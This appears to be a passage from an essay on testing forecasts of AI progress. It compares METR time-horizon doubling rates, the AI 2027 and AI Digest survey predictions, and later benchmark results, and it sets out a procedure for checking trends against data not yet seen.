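Such errors affect the doubling time only if they grew or shrank over the years. If the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2026 were three times too high, true growth between those years would be 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the doubling time would be 5.8 months instead of 5.2. How much Epoch AI's published trend would change depends on how many of its largest models are from Anthropic. Some developers have trained models, such as Grok 4, with much more compute than most Claude models used.

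Kaplan's figures also weaken the evidence for a link between compute and capability. Some of the best AI models of 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, a 2025 model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress could speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. In that case, an accurate forecast of compute would still poorly predict what AI models can do.

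## Checking extrapolations against data they had not seen

Because compute may be a poor guide to capability, a forecast of capability needs its own test. The forecaster writes down a number and a date, waits for new AI models, and compares the number with their results.

### What new data can test

Testing a pattern on new data removes the advantage gained by searching through many patterns. The best of many patterns tried on pure noise will often pass a test at the 5% level, but on new noise it will pass only 5% of the time, because it was chosen before the new data existed. Overfitting also stops helping, since the new points have different noise. Revising the dates of old fossils does not have this benefit, because the analyst is still using the same extinctions.

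Picking out the most accurate forecasters after the results are known has the same problem as searching past data for a pattern. If 421 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 13 would get all five right (421/2⁵). A few successful forecasts therefore mean little unless we know how many people tried.

New data also can't expose an error that they share with the old data. METR has mostly tested newly released AI models on tasks it already had. If the suite's tasks of four to eight hours happened to suit AI models, every model that reached that range would score too high, and a forecast of fast growth would look correct. Replacing the suite helps only if the tasks are new too, and about two thirds of the tasks in METR's January 2026 suite came from the old one. METR acknowledged that this overlap makes the agreement between the two suites' doubling times less informative.

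New tasks from the same people can also repeat an old bias. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that AI developers can train on any kind of task that a program can grade. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use in training, which is hard.

### The time-horizon trend after March 2025

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the newest model they had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, with a time horizon of about an hour. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 407 days after that release, on 7 April 2026, and METR measured its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given 3.8 hours at the paper's main estimate of a doubling every seven months, and 10 hours at its tentative estimate,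 for the period since 2024, of a doubling every four months.

The main estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about four. With yearly shocks of 0.4, six years of past data, and METR's measurement errors for both AI models added, Farmer and Lafond's formula for a random walk gives a typical error of a factor of about two over 407 days. A factor of four is two standard deviations, so a miss this large would happen about one time in 20 even if the underlying doubling time had stayed at seven months.

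In January 2026 METR published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for AI models since 2019, 2023 and 2024. The next table extends each rate from two starting points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The brackets give the range of forecasts across METR's 95% interval for the starting horizon, which is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (407 days) | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview (134 days) | Claude Opus 4.5 to METR's update of 20 November 2026 (361 days) |
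|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.2 h (2.3–7.5) | 8.6 h (4.6–20) | 19 h (10–44) |
| 131 days | 8.6 h (4.6–15) | 11 h (5.8–25) | 36 h (19–82) |
| 89 days | 24 h (13–42) | 15 h (8–34) | 89 h (47–202) |
| Measured | at least 16 h (8.5–55) | at least 16 h (8.5–55) | about 40 h |

METR fitted all three rates to AI models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so only the last 134 of the 407 days provide new data for testing them. Over such a short time, all three forecasts fall inside the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The 196-day rate seems to fail clearly over the full 407 days, because even the highest starting point gives less than 8.5 hours, but the fits already included data from the first 273 days.

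By November the forecasts had moved further apart. Faisal reported a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week. That is close to the 36 hours that the 131-day rate gives, while the 89-day rate, which had looked best in April, gives more than twice the reported figure. The update used different tasks, so the match is only rough, and the 196-day rate would give 44 hours if the starting horizon were high.

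The four-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 does even better. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20 November 2026, it gives a time horizon of 37 hours, while the seven-month doubling time gives 8. But the three-to-five-month range around the four-month estimate gives 18 to about 120 hours.

Nine months after the paper was published, Kwa judged that it had done well on its most important numbers, a doubling of time horizons every six to seven months and month-long tasks by about 2030. Kwa also noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold since publication. Doubling every seven months would have produced 2.4-fold growth, so time horizons were already growing faster than forecast.

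### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Some people overestimated the trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, with a few more AI models, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on the same tasks, so a few new points can change a short trend considerably.

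Forecasts in the following months were mostly too low. In December 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold, betting on *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), gave a 69% chance to a figure under 12 hours and 15% to 16 hours or more. Part of the error came from a change in METR's tasks. The question listed GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes as the latest record, but the same AI model reached 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's new tasks, which is 2.2 doublings from 16 hours instead of 2.8.

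In January, Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. November's figure of about 40 hours is at the top of that range, so her median was too low even after she raised it, but the forecast was not badly calibrated.

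*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that growth would return to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that developers had sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning, and could not keep expanding it once it took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's November figure of 110 days per doubling shows no such slowdown so far. Readers noticed that the 80% horizon had been growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, and some suspected that measurement noise had raised the recent 50% figures. The 80% figures can't confirm or rule this out, because METR calculates both from the same fitted curve.

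The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. According to gentic.news, an automated news site, the superforecasters expected in early May 2026 that the 80% horizon would be three to four hours at the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level the same month. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from three or four hours to eight within half a year. It would take until 2030 only if growth slowed sharply, and the time horizons had shown no sign of that.

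The same site overreacted in the other direction. It suggested that the 80% horizon might reach 24 hours before the end of the year, and discussed whether it could do so by the third quarter. Going from four hours to 24 between May and the end of September would take a doubling about every eight weeks, much faster than any trend METR has published.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A wider survey gives a fairer picture of forecasters because it includes everyone who took part. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the outcomes.

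| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
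| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were good overall, with some too high and others too low. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Of the forecasters who explained their predictions, some had argued that the test was hard instead of extending its past scores, and many thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On RE-Bench, titotal's deliberately naive sigmoid had levelled off at 0.5, but the best score ended at more than twice that. Some forecasters predicted too high a score, above 1.82, the highest average the seven tasks allow.

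An outdated baseline contributed to the error in the survey's revenue forecasts, but most of the error came from the growth rate. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

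These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI soon, so their success doesn't show that people in general can forecast benchmarks. But within the group, those who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### A forecasting group grades itself

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace. A quantity that takes nine months to reach a level the scenario predicted in six has a pace of 0.67. Overall, it found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

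That figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

SWE-bench Verified scores were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

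How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 simulation, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had circulated, which contained an error. The group picked the central run from among those in which AI matched the best programmers in March 2027. Both curves came from the same forecasters and the same simulation, so it is hard to separate the success of one from the failure of the other. Publishing a single exact curve in advance would have avoided this ambiguity.

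The group's members had pushed their dates later during 2025, and the 65% figure implied that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power slowed. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his forecast for when AI would replace human programmers at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had also cut the doubling time it assumed from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

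By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trusted time horizons less. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let AI replace programmers. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November caused the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

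Several simpler methods in the update give similar dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they draw on much the same evidence from METR and Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. Lifland and colleagues also reran their main simulation and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November, which gave a median of February 2027. Because they selected the runs to match that estimate, the agreement does not test the simulation. The dates also depend heavily on the filter, and they moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

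One of the group's remaining predictions already looks unlikely to hold. The central run that did well in 2025 puts the 80% horizon at about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026. In November the 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The scenario is therefore too fast by at least a factor of three on this measure, although its authors judge it too slow on how much AI speeds up research.

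### Other tasks and other benchmarks

A trend on software tasks is better supported if it also appears on unrelated tasks. METR tested this in a follow-up study by Kwa and Cheng (2025). On its website, METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. In a note, Kwa gives time horizons for mathematics that are fairly close to those for software, but those for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

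A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both fields improve at the same rate, visual computer use lags software by about three to three and a half years at 196 days per doubling, or about two years at 131 days. The rate of improvement carries over between fields better than the time horizon at a given date, so someone who applies "one working week" from METR's chart to office work may be years too early.

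The programming jobs whose price didn't predict AI models' success came from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance work. The time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models in other fields too. Nguyen and Fithian cite Kwa and Cheng, along with work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) on economic tasks, as critiques of the time horizon's validity outside software. They recommend that builders of such benchmarks also plot each task's difficulty for AI models against the time it takes people, so that readers can see how closely the two are related.

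METR also found that AI models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the answer. A forecast that correctly predicts performance on clean new tasks can still be wrong about performance in an ordinary workplace.

Scores on other benchmarks can also provide an estimate of the time horizon when METR hasn't measured it. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates one for Claude Mythos Preview from its ECI score. That score was so far above Claude Opus 4.6's that the usual conversion implied 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from 12 hours to 87. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ends at 55 hours. The conversion had worked for earlier AI models, but this estimate applied it to a higher score than any for which METR had measured a time horizon. The ECI score could also be too high for reasons that don't affect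 time horizons.

### A procedure for checking a trend

An analyst who finds a trend can test it as follows:

1. List every curve, start date and data series tried, including those that showed nothing.
2. Simulate series with the same dates and kind of noise but without the claimed pattern.
3. Repeat the whole search on each one, and count how often it finds a pattern as strong as the real one.
4. Hold back the latest points, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts them.
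5. Publish a forecast with a date and a range.
6. State in advance which result would refute it.

One example is the claim that AI time horizons have doubled every 110 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. METR alone published doubling times for three start dates on two task suites, which makes six attempts, not counting different curves or the 80% horizon.

Each simulated series would grow at the 196-day rate with random shocks. We would refit each one for all six combinations and keep the fastest rate. We can estimate the result without running the simulation by using the formula for a random walk. The AI models from GPT-4o in May 2024 to METR's November 2026 update cover about two and a half years. With yearly shocks of 0.4 and METR's measurement errors, a single window would show a rate as fast as 110 days about 0.1% of the time, and six attempts raise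 this to at most 1%. With shocks of 0.65, the chance is 1.5% for a single window and up to 9% for six attempts. The claim comfortably passes the usual 5% test with the smaller shocks and narrowly fails it with the larger ones, so the assumed noise matters more than the number of attempts.

The forecasts in the held-back test use only what Kwa and colleagues knew in March 2025. They had found that time horizons had doubled every four months since 2024. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have a time horizon of 4.7 hours. Doubling every seven months would give 2.4 hours. METR measured 5.3 hours, which supports the faster rate, though it used largely the same tasks to measure both models.

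The dated forecast starts from about 40 hours on 20 November 2026. A doubling every 110 days gives 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year later. With shocks of 0.65 and measurement errors as large as those for Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% range runs from about 110 to 1,500 hours. The forecast must also specify the task suite and what happens if METR changes it or reports only a lower bound, as it did in May 2026.

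*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the main predictions of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source AI models would fade. For every verdict, the scorecard also stated in advance what evidence would reverse it.

A best time horizon below 110 hours in November 2027 would refute the claim that the horizon doubles every 110 days. A result above 110 hours would not confirm it, because a 196-day doubling time predicts 145 hours for that date, which is within the 110-day forecast's range. The two forecasts separate only in November 2028, when the 110-day rate predicts about 4,000 hours, with a range that starts at 660, and the 196-day rate predicts 530.
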